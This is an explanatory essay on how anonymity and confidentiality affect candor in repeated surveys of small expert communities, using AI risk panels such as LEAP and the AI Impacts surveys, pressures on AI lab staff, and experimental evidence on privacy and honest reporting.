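# Anonymity and candor in repeated surveys of small expert communities

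## Why a repeated survey needs to recognize its respondents

An expert panel survey questions the same group of specialists, called the panel, in repeated rounds called waves. Researchers run such surveys when nobody can measure the quantity of interest directly, such as the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. To learn whether individual experts change their minds, the researchers have to recognize each returning respondent. But the experts may have reasons to prefer not to be recognized. Some work for the companies whose products they are assessing, others depend on a handful of funders, and in a small field colleagues can often guess who wrote what. If that worries them, it reduces candor, the degree to which a reported answer matches what the respondent believes.

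### Joining two answers

Ruth, an invented respondent, is a safety researcher at a company that trains large general-purpose AI models. In a 2026 survey, she puts the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 at 10%. When the survey is repeated a year later, she answers 20%. The question is similar to one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), where the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly.

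The researchers' files now hold two rows for Ruth, one per year, but the numbers in them, 10 and 20, don't show that both rows are hers. Joining the rows is called linkage, and it requires knowing only that the same person produced both. An email address, a login, or a code that Ruth types in both times would show this. The researchers don't need to know who she is or where she works, but the easiest method, keeping a list of email addresses next to the answers, reveals both.

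If a survey doesn't link each person's answers from year to year, its organizers can't tell from the averages whether experts changed their minds or different experts responded. Suppose a hundred experts answer each year, and the average estimate rises from 10% to 14%. The same hundred people may have answered twice and each gone up by four points. Or all hundred may have said 10% the first year, and then 40 dropped out and were replaced by newcomers whose estimates averaged 20%. If the other 60 said 10% again, the second year's average would be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%, even though nobody changed their mind.

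With linkage the researchers can split the change into its parts. Call the people who answer both times stayers, and let s₁ and s₂ be their average answers in the first and second wave. Let l₁ be the average of those who left after the first wave, and j₂ the average of those who joined for the second. If leavers made up a share a of the first wave and joiners a share b of the second, then:

change in average = (s₂ − s₁) + b(j₂ − s₂) − a(l₁ − s₁)

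The first term is the effect of people changing their minds, the second is the effect of newcomers, and the last is the effect of people leaving. In the example where nobody changed their mind, all four points come from the middle term, 0.4 × (20 − 10). An unlinked survey yields only the left-hand side. This is a serious gap for anyone using the results, because they can't tell whether experts saw new evidence and became more worried or the field hired people who were already worried.

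An average can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, repeated a question for the first time in April and May 2026. It asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and level 8 a "technology of the century" such as electricity. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) answered in both waves, about nine months apart. The experts' mean rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of participants went up by more than a full level and 11% went down by more than one. Some of that is surely noise, since people who answer the same hard question twice rarely give the same number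 even if their view hasn't changed. Linking each person's answers across waves doesn't remove the noise, but it does let a panel detect smaller changes in the average with the same number of people.

### Anonymous, confidential and pseudonymous surveys

Survey invitations use the word "anonymous" loosely. Strictly, a survey is anonymous only if nobody, including the researchers, can tell who gave which answers. In a confidential survey, the researchers can tell but promise not to reveal it. A pseudonymous survey files each person's answers under a pseudonym, a code that replaces the person's name and stays the same across waves. The key holder is the person or body that can turn the code back into a name.

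How well pseudonymity protects Ruth depends on who holds the key. If the research team holds it, the survey is in effect only confidential, because the team can still look her up. If a separate body holds it, the team can follow her from year to year without looking her up.

| Who might identify Ruth | Anonymous | Confidential | Pseudonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | No | Yes | Yes, if it holds the key |
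| Company hosting the survey | No, provided it logs no internet addresses or personal links | Yes, if it stores names with answers | Yes, if it holds the key or keeps such logs |
| Her employer | Only by monitoring her device or guessing from the results | The same, or through a leak from the team | The same, or through a leak of both answers and key |
| A court | No record exists to demand | Yes, if it can order the team to hand over its files | Yes, if it can also reach the key holder |
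| A reader of the results | By guessing from details | By guessing from details | By guessing from details, with several waves to go on |

A court's power to compel disclosure depends on the country and on any legal protection the study has. The survey's designers mainly control whether there is anything to disclose.

None of the three designs does much about the last row of the table. Facts such as employer or years of experience are indirect identifiers, which narrow down who Ruth could be without naming her. If a published table shows one answer from a safety researcher at an AI company in London with nine years' experience, her colleagues may be able to identify her without a key. Re-identification means working out who gave a set of answers after the name has been removed. Because indirect identifiers can make this possible, deleting names is not enough to make a survey anonymous.

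Standing panels mostly promise confidentiality. SciOPS, a panel of working scientists with doctorates, tells members that their responses are confidential and that it will use them only in "de-identified and aggregated form". RAND, in the *Frequently Asked Questions* for its American Life Panel, commits not to link names with responses in any dataset, publication or presentation. This promise covers only what RAND releases, so its own staff could still know who gave each answer.

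AI risk research also uses "anonymous" in the looser sense. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the contributions of 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds, as "collected anonymously". But the experts could see their peers' responses and then update their own earlier ratings, so some system had to track whose ratings were whose. The study used the Delphi method, in which "anonymous" traditionally means that panelists don't know which colleague wrote which comment. In the strict terms above, it was confidential or pseudonymous. Many participants are also named as authors or in the acknowledgements, so anyone can look up much of the membership, though not their answers.

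### The size of the field

How much a job description narrows down who a respondent is depends on how many people it might fit. AI safety has no membership roll, and a count will vary widely depending on whether it includes policy staff, students and people who work on safety part-time. Grace's *FAQ* defines the AI safety community as people whose professional focus is reducing existential risk from AI, and describes its academic part as small. A 2023 survey gives a rough upper limit for that part. It went to around 20,000 authors at leading AI publication venues, and 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. If the interested authors were no less likely to reply than the others, there were at most about 2,000 of them on the list.

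The number of safety researchers on that list must be lower, since many people are interested in a subject without working on it, and Grace thinks safety researchers were especially keen to take part. But the list also left out everyone who had not recently published in those venues, including most policy researchers and probably many company staff. A few thousand people worldwide seems a reasonable working assumption for the whole field.

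### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe LEAP as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. It began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years, with a survey roughly every month. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 AI policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry experts and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

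The team picked its experts by name. It drew up lists of about 4,000 people from citation databases, top-rated conference papers, the credits of leading AI models, company staff records and think-tank web pages. It also asked invitees to suggest two people they expected to agree with, two they expected to disagree with, and anyone else suitable. These suggestions led to another 172 invitations. Staff of the leading AI labs were 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with close links to AI safety, were 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. The team counted anyone working on AI safety or existential risk in that group, so a panel of 339 would contain at most about 95 people working on either subject. Ruth's company would employ only a few of them.

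Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or $166.67 per survey. They also write a reason for each forecast, 92 words on average, and the best reasons win prizes.

Accuracy wins prizes too, and the scoring is meant to make honesty pay. For yes-or-no events LEAP uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Ruth believes the probability is p and reports q. Her expected penalty is

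p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't control the second part. The first is zero only if she reports what she believes, so any departure from that worsens her score on average. Murphy and colleagues concede that large prizes for the very top forecasters can undermine this incentive by rewarding extreme answers. A bigger problem for risk estimates is that no one will be awarding prizes in 2100. Where no outcome is available, LEAP plans to score people against the panel's own later estimates or against other participants' forecasts, though it had not yet chosen a method for the latter when the paper came out. The financial incentive is therefore weakest on the catastrophe questions, which Ruth's employer might care about most.

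Surprisingly little of this design requires anyone to keep Ruth's name beside her answers:

- Recruitment needs her name, because the team chose her for who she is. Once she has enrolled, the traits used for weighting, such as experience and type of employer, could sit under a code.
- Payment needs her name or account details and a note that she finished the survey. It doesn't need her answers.
- Accuracy prizes are harder. Some forecasts made in 2025 resolve in 2030, so somebody has to preserve the connection between a forecast and a payee for five years. A key holder could do it by receiving a list of winning codes and paying the people behind them. Prizes for written reasons work the same way.
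- Repeated questions, and feedback to panelists on their own accuracy, need only a stable pseudonym.

A survey can collect written reasons without identifying its respondents, but those reasons can reveal who wrote them. Skipping a question, a form of nonresponse, can also reveal a respondent's identity. Murphy and colleagues mention that several panelists skip questions because they have inside information, which hints at where they work.

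Murphy and colleagues describe how LEAP recruits, pays and scores its experts, but they mention no confidentiality pledge and do not say whether the team stores names apart from answers. The consent form may well cover both, but without it, the evidence is what the project does in public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) quotes panelists' reasons without names, though sometimes with a label such as "one mathematician", and Murphy and colleagues say they are looking into "privacy-preserving methods" for displaying more of them. Whatever the form's terms, LEAP cannot be anonymous in the strict sense, because the institute has already matched individual forecasts across waves, and *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement, lists tracking whose predictions prove most accurate as one of its aims.

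Matching also lets LEAP check whether the experts who left held different views from those who stayed, because it has the leavers' earlier answers. Expert completions fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third, and the team says it will watch for such differences.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions. For the 2023 round, Grace reports, the team wrote individually to every author it could reach from six publication venues, offered payment, and heard back from 2,778 people, or 15%. So the team had names and email addresses and had to arrange payments, much as LEAP does. But the headline results treat each year's respondents as a separate sample.

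The most striking of those comparisons comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which might well have changed people's minds, but the sample also grew from 738 authors at two venues to 2,778 at six. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the old and new venues held similar opinions, so adding venues probably explains little of the shift.

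That check leaves out turnover within the venues. Each survey went to people who had published there in the previous year, and in a fast-growing field many of them are new each time. Newcomers are unlikely to account for the whole thirteen-year shift. If half the respondents had been new and the rest had not changed their forecasts, the newcomers would have had to expect the milestone about 26 years sooner than everyone else. Still, the two averages are not enough to determine how much of the shift came from people changing their minds and how much came from turnover.

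Murphy and colleagues identify only two analyses that followed individuals from the 2016 survey, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Stein-Perlman and Grace, both from 2022. Both matched some of their own respondents to their 2016 answers. This was presumably possible because someone had kept a record of who gave which answers. The team could defensibly have deleted that record to protect its respondents, but then nobody could have rebuilt it six years later.

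## Working out what respondents risk by answering honestly

Linkage shows that Ruth's answer rose from 10% to 20%, but not whether her belief changed. She may have thought 20% all along and given the lower figure in the first year because she worried about who would see it. If her colleagues then began to discuss such numbers openly, she might have felt safe giving her real one, and her greater candor would look like a change in belief.

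A reported answer is the respondent's belief plus some distortion, so for any one person:

change in answer = change in belief + change in distortion

A distortion that stays the same in every wave doesn't affect the measured change between waves. If a respondent always subtracts ten points from her true estimate, her answers are wrong but the difference between them is right. If the amount she subtracts varies with the mood at her company, the difference is wrong too, and it looks exactly like an expert updating on evidence. Anyone running a panel therefore needs to know what respondents have to fear and whether that is changing between waves.

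### Three ways fear changes the data

A worried respondent can report a number slightly different from the one she believes, skip the question or refuse to take part. Suppose nine experts believe the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50%. The median is 10%. Only Ruth, whose estimate is 20%, and the experts at 15% and 30% work for AI companies.

| What the three company experts do | Answers on file (%) | Reported median |
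|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50 | 10% |
| Cut their estimates by a third | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 10, 13, 20, 50 | 10% |
| All say 5% | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 10, 50 | 5% |
| Skip the question | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 50 | 5% |
| Refuse the survey | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 50, with the same three missing from every other question | 5% |

Mild shading doesn't change the median, because the median depends only on how many answers lie on either side of it, though the mean would fall from 15.3% to 12.9%. Shading changes the median once it moves answers from one side to the other. Skipping and refusing can distort the result more easily, because they remove three high answers entirely, however slight the respondents' worry. A reader who sees only "5%" can't tell which of the last three rows it came from.

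Researchers know who skipped a question, and in a linked panel they can look up what that person said last time. If someone refused to take part, they know only what was on the invitation list, such as the person's employer. The usual remedy is weighting, which means counting the answers of an underrepresented group more heavily. Murphy and colleagues did this for LEAP, raising top-lab staff from 8% of the first wave's experts to a weighted share of 16%, close to their 18% share of invitees. The headline results barely changed. But weighting helps only if the staff who answer think like the staff who refuse. If worried staff refuse, weighting counts their unworried colleagues' answers more heavily.

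Shading is the hardest of the three to deal with because it leaves no trace. If Ruth answers 5%, the file doesn't show whether she believes that number or made it up.

### Who can punish whom

Respondents answer to different people, and the pressures don't all point the same way.

| Respondent | Who has power over them | What they could lose | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Managers, colleagues, investors | Job, shares, influence over decisions | Down, though perhaps up where concern is the norm |
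| Former company staff | Old employer, future employers | Shares they still hold, references | Down |
| Staff of safety nonprofits, and researchers on safety grants | Funders, close colleagues | Grants, jobs, standing in the community | Up |
| Academics outside AI safety | Reviewers, hiring committees, peers | A reputation for good judgment | Away from either extreme |
| Policy advisers | Officials, journalists, political opponents | Access and credibility | Toward whatever their audience considers serious |

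Most of this table is inferred from incentives. Nearly all the documented cases involve company staff, and there is no comparable record of a funder punishing a grantee for a low estimate. That might be because it doesn't happen, or because not renewing a grant leaves less of a paper trail than dismissing someone. Still, if a donor funds a researcher because the donor thinks AI could kill everyone, the researcher has an incentive not to put the risk at 0.1%.

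LEAP has a small version of this problem. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, helped pay for it, so some panelists may be answering a survey that their own funder supports. There is no sign that the funder sees individual answers, but respondents might not know that, and the organizers could tell them in one sentence.

With pressures in both directions, an average could be roughly right by luck even if every group's answers were wrong. This is unreliable because the balance depends on how many people in each group respond, which changes from wave to wave.

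### Hidden beliefs and guarded reputations

The economist Timur Kuran, who coined the term "preference falsification", defines it in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) as misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. He also discusses people misrepresenting their beliefs, which is the relevant case here. People weigh the satisfaction of saying what they think against the social penalty for disagreeing, which depends on how many others are already saying the same thing.

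When people's willingness to state a view depends on how many others have stated it, a small change in one person's willingness can greatly change what the group says publicly. Suppose ten colleagues all privately put the risk at 20%. One will say so regardless, the next will say so once one person has, the next once two have, and so on, so all ten end up saying it. If the second person instead waits for two people to speak, only the first person speaks, and an outsider concludes that nine out of ten are unconcerned, even though all ten still put the risk at 20%.

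In a repeated survey, one resignation or one frank post by a senior colleague could prompt many respondents to voice concerns they had kept to themselves, and the next round would show a dramatic rise in concern. A confidential survey should be less prone to this than a public debate, but only if respondents trust that their answers will stay confidential. The survey's own results can also affect what respondents feel free to say. When LEAP's results come out, participants can compare their forecasts with everyone else's and see what a normal answer looks like.

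In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen model a forecaster who wants to look well informed and whose audience judges her skill by comparing her forecast with what happens. This comparison doesn't lead her to forecast honestly. LEAP, for example, asks what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030, and the median expert says 18%. Suppose Ruth's own evidence, taken alone, suggests 38%, and she thinks it deserves the same weight as the consensus. Her honest forecast is halfway between, 28%.

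If she reports 28%, her audience works backwards and infers that her evidence said 38%. Yet she herself expects the outcome to be about 28%, so she expects her evidence to look ten points off. She would rather have the audience think her evidence said 28%. To give that impression, she reports halfway between 18 and 28, which is 23%. In symbols, if c is the consensus and h her honest forecast, she reports

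r = (h + c)/2

So she moves toward the consensus twice, first because the consensus is informative and then again for show.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also find that once the audience expects shading, it stops taking forecasts at face value, and the forecasts end up vague rather than systematically shaded. In their analysis of a contest that only the best forecaster wins, the incentive reverses. People exaggerate their differences from the crowd, because being right along with everyone else wins nothing. An academic protecting a reputation is closer to the first situation, and a panelist competing for a top prize is closer to the second.

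Neither model fits catastrophe questions well, because there is no outcome to judge respondents by. The audience can only compare Ruth's number with what it already believes, which probably increases the pressure to stay near the consensus. But if Ruth is confident that nobody will connect the number with her, she has no reputation to protect and this pressure disappears.

### Pressure on company staff

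In the best-known case, Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years on its governance and safety teams. He focused on forecasting there, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. OpenAI required him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company if he wanted to keep nearly $2 million in vested equity, meaning shares he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he refused, and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

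A survey answer of just "20%" would hardly break a promise not to disparage a former employer. But LEAP also asks for written reasons, and one that says the employer cuts corners might well break it.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation".

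Others worried about losing influence more than about losing their jobs. Earlier that year, the company Gladstone AI had spoken to more than 200 experts, including staff of the leading labs, for a report to the US State Department. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said in TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* that many who raised concerns privately expected to lose their say in key decisions if they went public. An AI employee who answered an anonymous survey, quoted in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* by Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), expected official reporting channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Wilson and colleagues give no figures for how many respondents felt this way. All of these people came forward with concerns, so their accounts can't show how common the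 fear is among staff in general.

In a more recent, disputed case, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues observe, hardly anyone could prove that such a firing was retaliation. Who is right matters little to a survey organizer, because colleagues who can't tell may become cautious either way.

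Perhaps the most relevant incident for a survey is a leak investigation. AIWI reports that OpenAI, trying to find a journalist's source, built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and compared them with the published story. The same method would work on a paragraph from a survey. If Ruth explains her 20% with an argument she has also made on Slack, her employer may be able to identify her even if the organizers print the paragraph without her name. There is no evidence that any company has done this to a survey respondent.

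Ruth has somewhat more legal protection in late 2026 than Kokotajlo had, but very little of it would apply to a survey. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects staff who disclose certain safety risks, but according to Sayidali and colleagues, the risk must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who is eligible. New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Most states protect only people who report a breach of the law, but New York also protects those who report specific dangers to public health or safety.

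No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors introduced in May 2025. It would cover AI employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" threat to the public or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Ioanes (2026) reported in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* that Congress was still fighting over the bill on 12 November.

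Even the strongest of these texts would probably not help Ruth. Whistleblower laws protect people who report particular dangers to their employer or the authorities. A respondent who tells a research institute that the chance of catastrophe is 20% is giving an opinion about the future of the whole industry, without naming a specific danger or reporting to a government body. So an organizer shouldn't reassure respondents by pointing to whistleblower protection.

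Company policy matters more, and it is hard to check from outside. In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only leading developer that had published its whistleblowing policy, and such policies cover reports of misconduct rather than surveys. Ruth needs to know whether she may answer outside surveys, whether she may accept $2,000 a year for it, and which topics are off limits. An organizer could ask the companies and pass their replies on to invitees. This would take little effort, and the pattern of replies would also be informative.

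### Staff who publish high estimates under their own names

Some company staff are clearly willing to voice alarm in public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Two current employees then supported parts of his post. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that staff earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade." Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, claimed in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) reports the exchange in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* and mentions no penalty for either man, though the story appeared two days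 after Coxon's post. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs had signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development.

If Hubinger gives a figure above 10% on social media, he has little reason to give 2% in a confidential survey. A public estimate like that is strong evidence against the idea that every company employee hides a high estimate.

It is weaker evidence about anyone else. Hubinger and Marks are senior and would be hard to replace, and Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. They face almost none of the social penalties Kuran describes for giving a high number there. The riskier opinion at such an employer may be that the risk is 0.1% and the safety teams are wasting their time, or that the company should stop building. A junior researcher who privately thinks the risk is 1% might give a higher number because,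 if Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, her honest answer would put her at odds with her bosses. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the same incentive that pushes answers down at one company should push them up at another.

Employers seem to differ. Coxon thought that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the risks and raced anyway. This is one man's impression, formed as he was leaving, but it is a reason not to treat "industry" as a single group when looking for distortion. If a panel averages answers from a company where 20% sounds hysterical with answers from one where 1% sounds naive, opposite distortions could cancel out, and the panel could find no bias in its industry experts even if both groups had shaded their answers.

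The letter is also hard to interpret because signing alongside 1,300 others is much safer than speaking alone. The signatories asked for a policy without stating a probability, so many people with quite low estimates could sign it.

Employees who own shares in their company also have a financial interest in how dangerous its product sounds, and companies about to list on the stock market usually restrict what their staff say about the business. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, at a reported valuation of up to $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own, at a reported valuation of over $1 trillion. A survey wave conducted while companies are preparing to list may get different answers, or fewer, than an earlier wave.

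### Why so few lab staff joined the panel

For staff of the top labs, the drop from 18% of LEAP's invitees to 8% of its respondents looks larger as a ratio of response rates:

(8/18) ÷ (92/82) ≈ 0.40

A lab employee was thus about 40% as likely to take part as any other invitee. By the same calculation, people with ties to effective altruism were 2.4 times as likely as others to take part. Both figures are what one would expect if lab staff were afraid to take part and safety-minded people were keen to. But Murphy and colleagues don't explain why lab employees took part less often, and several more ordinary explanations also fit.

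One explanation for the low response rate from industry is that people there are busy and don't answer surveys. LEAP's response counts support this quite well. The team listed 1,640 people as industry experts and got 57 participants, or 3.5%. From its lists of computer scientists, economists and policy experts, it got 223 out of 2,373, or 9.4%. The industry list included engineers at firms such as Databricks, Waymo and Anduril, which don't train frontier language models and have less reason to mind what their staff think about extinction. If these engineers had replied at the 9.4% rate and no lab employees had replied, lab staff would have had to make up 63% of the list to bring the overall rate down to 3.5%. They were probably well under half of it, and some of them did reply. So engineers outside the frontier labs must have been reluctant too, which fear of an AI lab can't explain.

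Workload would explain it. Each survey takes a median of 44 minutes, so the fee works out to about $227 an hour. This is good money for a doctoral student, but it may not tempt an engineer with valuable stock options.

Bad contact details could also contribute to the gap between invitees and respondents. The team wanted 550 people from well-funded AI companies but could identify only 370, because its database had no contacts for ten of the thirty companies. The people it couldn't identify were never invited, so they aren't part of that gap. But if the addresses it found were often out of date, some people counted as refusing never read the invitation.

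Refusals due to company policy are harder to separate from refusals due to fear. An employee whose contract forbids paid outside work will decline without being afraid. She would presumably decline an anonymous survey too, so better privacy might bring back frightened respondents but not her.

Attrition after enrollment doesn't settle the matter. Between the second and third waves, completions by industry experts fell by 5.3%, more than for economists (1.7%) and computer scientists (4.7%) but less than for policy experts (7.2%). Each of these percentages represents only a handful of people.

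The skipped questions suggest a reason other than fear. Murphy and colleagues attribute them to inside information, which makes sense on a panel that asks how well AI systems will score on a named test by a certain date, since an employee may have seen the score of an unreleased model. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, what insiders know that well-connected outsiders don't is mainly commercially relevant or otherwise sensitive. Ruth may keep such a secret out of loyalty or because she would lose her job if she shared it, and a skipped question doesn't show which.

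The pattern of blanks could separate the two, however. Someone protecting secrets would probably skip questions about next year's capabilities but answer one about 2100, on which her employer has no secret data. Someone afraid of looking alarmist would probably do the reverse. Someone short of time would probably leave blanks toward the end of the survey, whatever the topic. LEAP has the data to check this by type of employer, and publishing the results would be useful.

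On present evidence, workload and general reluctance in industry probably explain much of the gap. Fear may account for some of the rest, but LEAP's published figures can be explained without it.

### How large the distortion could be

No published study appears to have measured how much fear distorts AI risk estimates. The evidence above shows that some staff feared retaliation for speaking up, that the law gives them little protection, and that others speak freely, but it includes no comparison of survey answers with private beliefs. An experiment could come closest to measuring the distortion by asking similar experts the same question under different degrees of privacy.

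LEAP compares its types of expert and finds that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists give much the same forecasts. If company staff were shading their forecasts heavily downward and policy staff upward, one might expect a visible gap. But the first three waves dealt mainly with AI's progress, uses and broad effects on society, where honest answers carry less risk than they do on extinction. Company staff could also privately hold higher estimates and shade them down to match everyone else's.

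We can at least limit how far the missing lab staff could have shifted the reported median. Eight of every 100 experts on the panel work at top labs, and about 12 more would have had to join for lab staff to reach 18% (20 out of 112). In the worst case, all 12 would have answered above the reported median. The 50 people below it would then be 50 out of 112, so LEAP's reported median would be the fuller panel's 45th percentile. Where many experts give the same round number, such as 5% or 10%, the fuller panel's median may even equal the reported one.

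The limit is so tight only because lab staff are a small part of the panel. It doesn't apply to a median for lab staff alone, which rests on about 27 people and may well be the figure a journalist finds most interesting. The limit also assumes that the experts who answered were candid. Lab staff who didn't respond are a minor part of the nonresponse, since only about 7% of the people on LEAP's four expert lists took part. If willingness to answer is correlated with concern about AI across everyone on those lists, the effect on the median could be far larger than the effect of lab staff staying away.

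## Testing whether anonymity makes answers more candid

For decades, researchers have tested whether a survey's privacy changes people's answers, mostly by asking students, patients and hospital staff about things they would rather not admit. The results are more mixed than one might expect, and few of the studies surveyed experts.

### Answers that researchers could check

Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, report the largest effect. They gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates, some anonymously and the rest under a promise of confidentiality. They had separate evidence about cheating for 79 of the students. Among those who had cheated, 25% admitted it under confidentiality and 74% under anonymity. Telling students that a behavior was common or rare did not change what they admitted.

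At most 79 students can have cheated, so these percentages are rough. Even if all 79 had, with half in each condition, the 49-point gap would have a margin of error of about 19 points, which still leaves a very large effect. But Ruth may have less to fear from a confidential survey than these students did, because a university can punish cheating, while her 20% breaks no rule.

Greater privacy doesn't make everyone honest, either. A quarter of the cheaters denied cheating even when nobody could identify them. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) compared graduates' answers with their university records. Of those with a poor grade average, 83% denied it to a telephone interviewer and 62% denied it in an online form, according to the summary in *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012).

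Most researchers have no records to check answers against, so they assume that more admissions mean more honesty. Gnambs and Kaspar made this assumption in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, a meta-analysis of 460 comparisons covering 125,672 people. Respondents admitted more undesirable behavior on a computer than on paper, especially when the behavior was highly sensitive. The assumption is reasonable for drug use or cheating, since few people confess to something they didn't do. It is much less reasonable for risk estimates, because some experts have reasons to exaggerate the risk and others to understate it.

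### Less fear and less care

Anonymity removes a reason to lie, but it also removes a reason to answer carefully, because anonymous respondents can't be asked to defend their answers. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues tested this in *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports* (2012). In three studies of college students, complete anonymity sometimes increased reports of undesirable traits, but it consistently made answers less accurate. Anonymous students also took more shortcuts when answering.

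Whether shading or rushing matters more depends on what the survey is for. Suppose Ruth's true estimate is 20%. In a confidential survey she thinks carefully but reports 14%, so she is off by 6 points. In an anonymous one she has no reason to shade her answer, but she rushes and is typically off by 8 points in either direction, which makes her individual answer worse. If a hundred experts like her are averaged, their rushing errors largely cancel, leaving an error of about 8/√100 = 0.8 points. The shading doesn't cancel, so the confidential average is still 6 points too low.

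So a panel that answers honestly but carelessly can give more accurate estimates than one that is careful but frightened, as long as the careless errors cancel out. They tend not to for small probabilities, because an expert who believes 0.5% can err by at most half a percentage point downward but by almost a hundred upward. If one in ten such experts carelessly types 50%, the group's mean rises by about 5 points without anyone becoming more candid. The median barely changes, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

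Carelessness also does more harm in a repeated survey than in a single one. If Ruth rushes her answer in two consecutive waves, both answers are noisy, so more of the apparent change between them is noise.

### Promises, refusals and different respondents

A promise of confidentiality does little by itself to improve response. *Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) pooled the experiments and found no general tendency for stronger assurances to improve response, though there was a small but statistically significant improvement where the questions were sensitive. In an experiment by Dillman, Singer and Clark on 30,000 US households, two different confidentiality assurances on a short census form made no significant difference to how many households returned it, but telling people that the law required an answer did.

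The wording and timing of confidentiality assurances can affect how people respond. In 1992, Singer, Hippler and Schwarz found that an elaborate assurance could make people less willing to take part, apparently because it led them to expect alarming questions. In an earlier interview study, Singer found that people promised absolute confidentiality skipped fewer of the sensitive questions about their behavior. That study also contained hints that people gave better answers if they signed the consent form after the interview instead of before. A survey of AI experts might therefore do better with two plain sentences about who can see the answers than with a page of legal reassurance.

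Hospital staff are a closer match for Ruth than census households are. In *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias*, Perneger, Cullati and colleagues (2014) asked doctors and nurses at their own Geneva hospital about care they regretted giving. The researchers numbered the return envelopes of 1,100 people, explaining that the number only served to avoid unnecessary reminders, and left the envelopes of another 500 unnumbered.

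The questionnaire was completed by 30.3% of eligible staff when the envelopes were numbered and 35.0% when they were not. The explicit refusal rate was 23.1% with numbers and 17.5% without. Only the difference in refusals was statistically significant, and the unnumbered envelopes went out two months later, so something else may have changed in between. Perneger and colleagues pooled their result with six earlier experiments and found that identifying codes lowered the response rate by 2.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.4).

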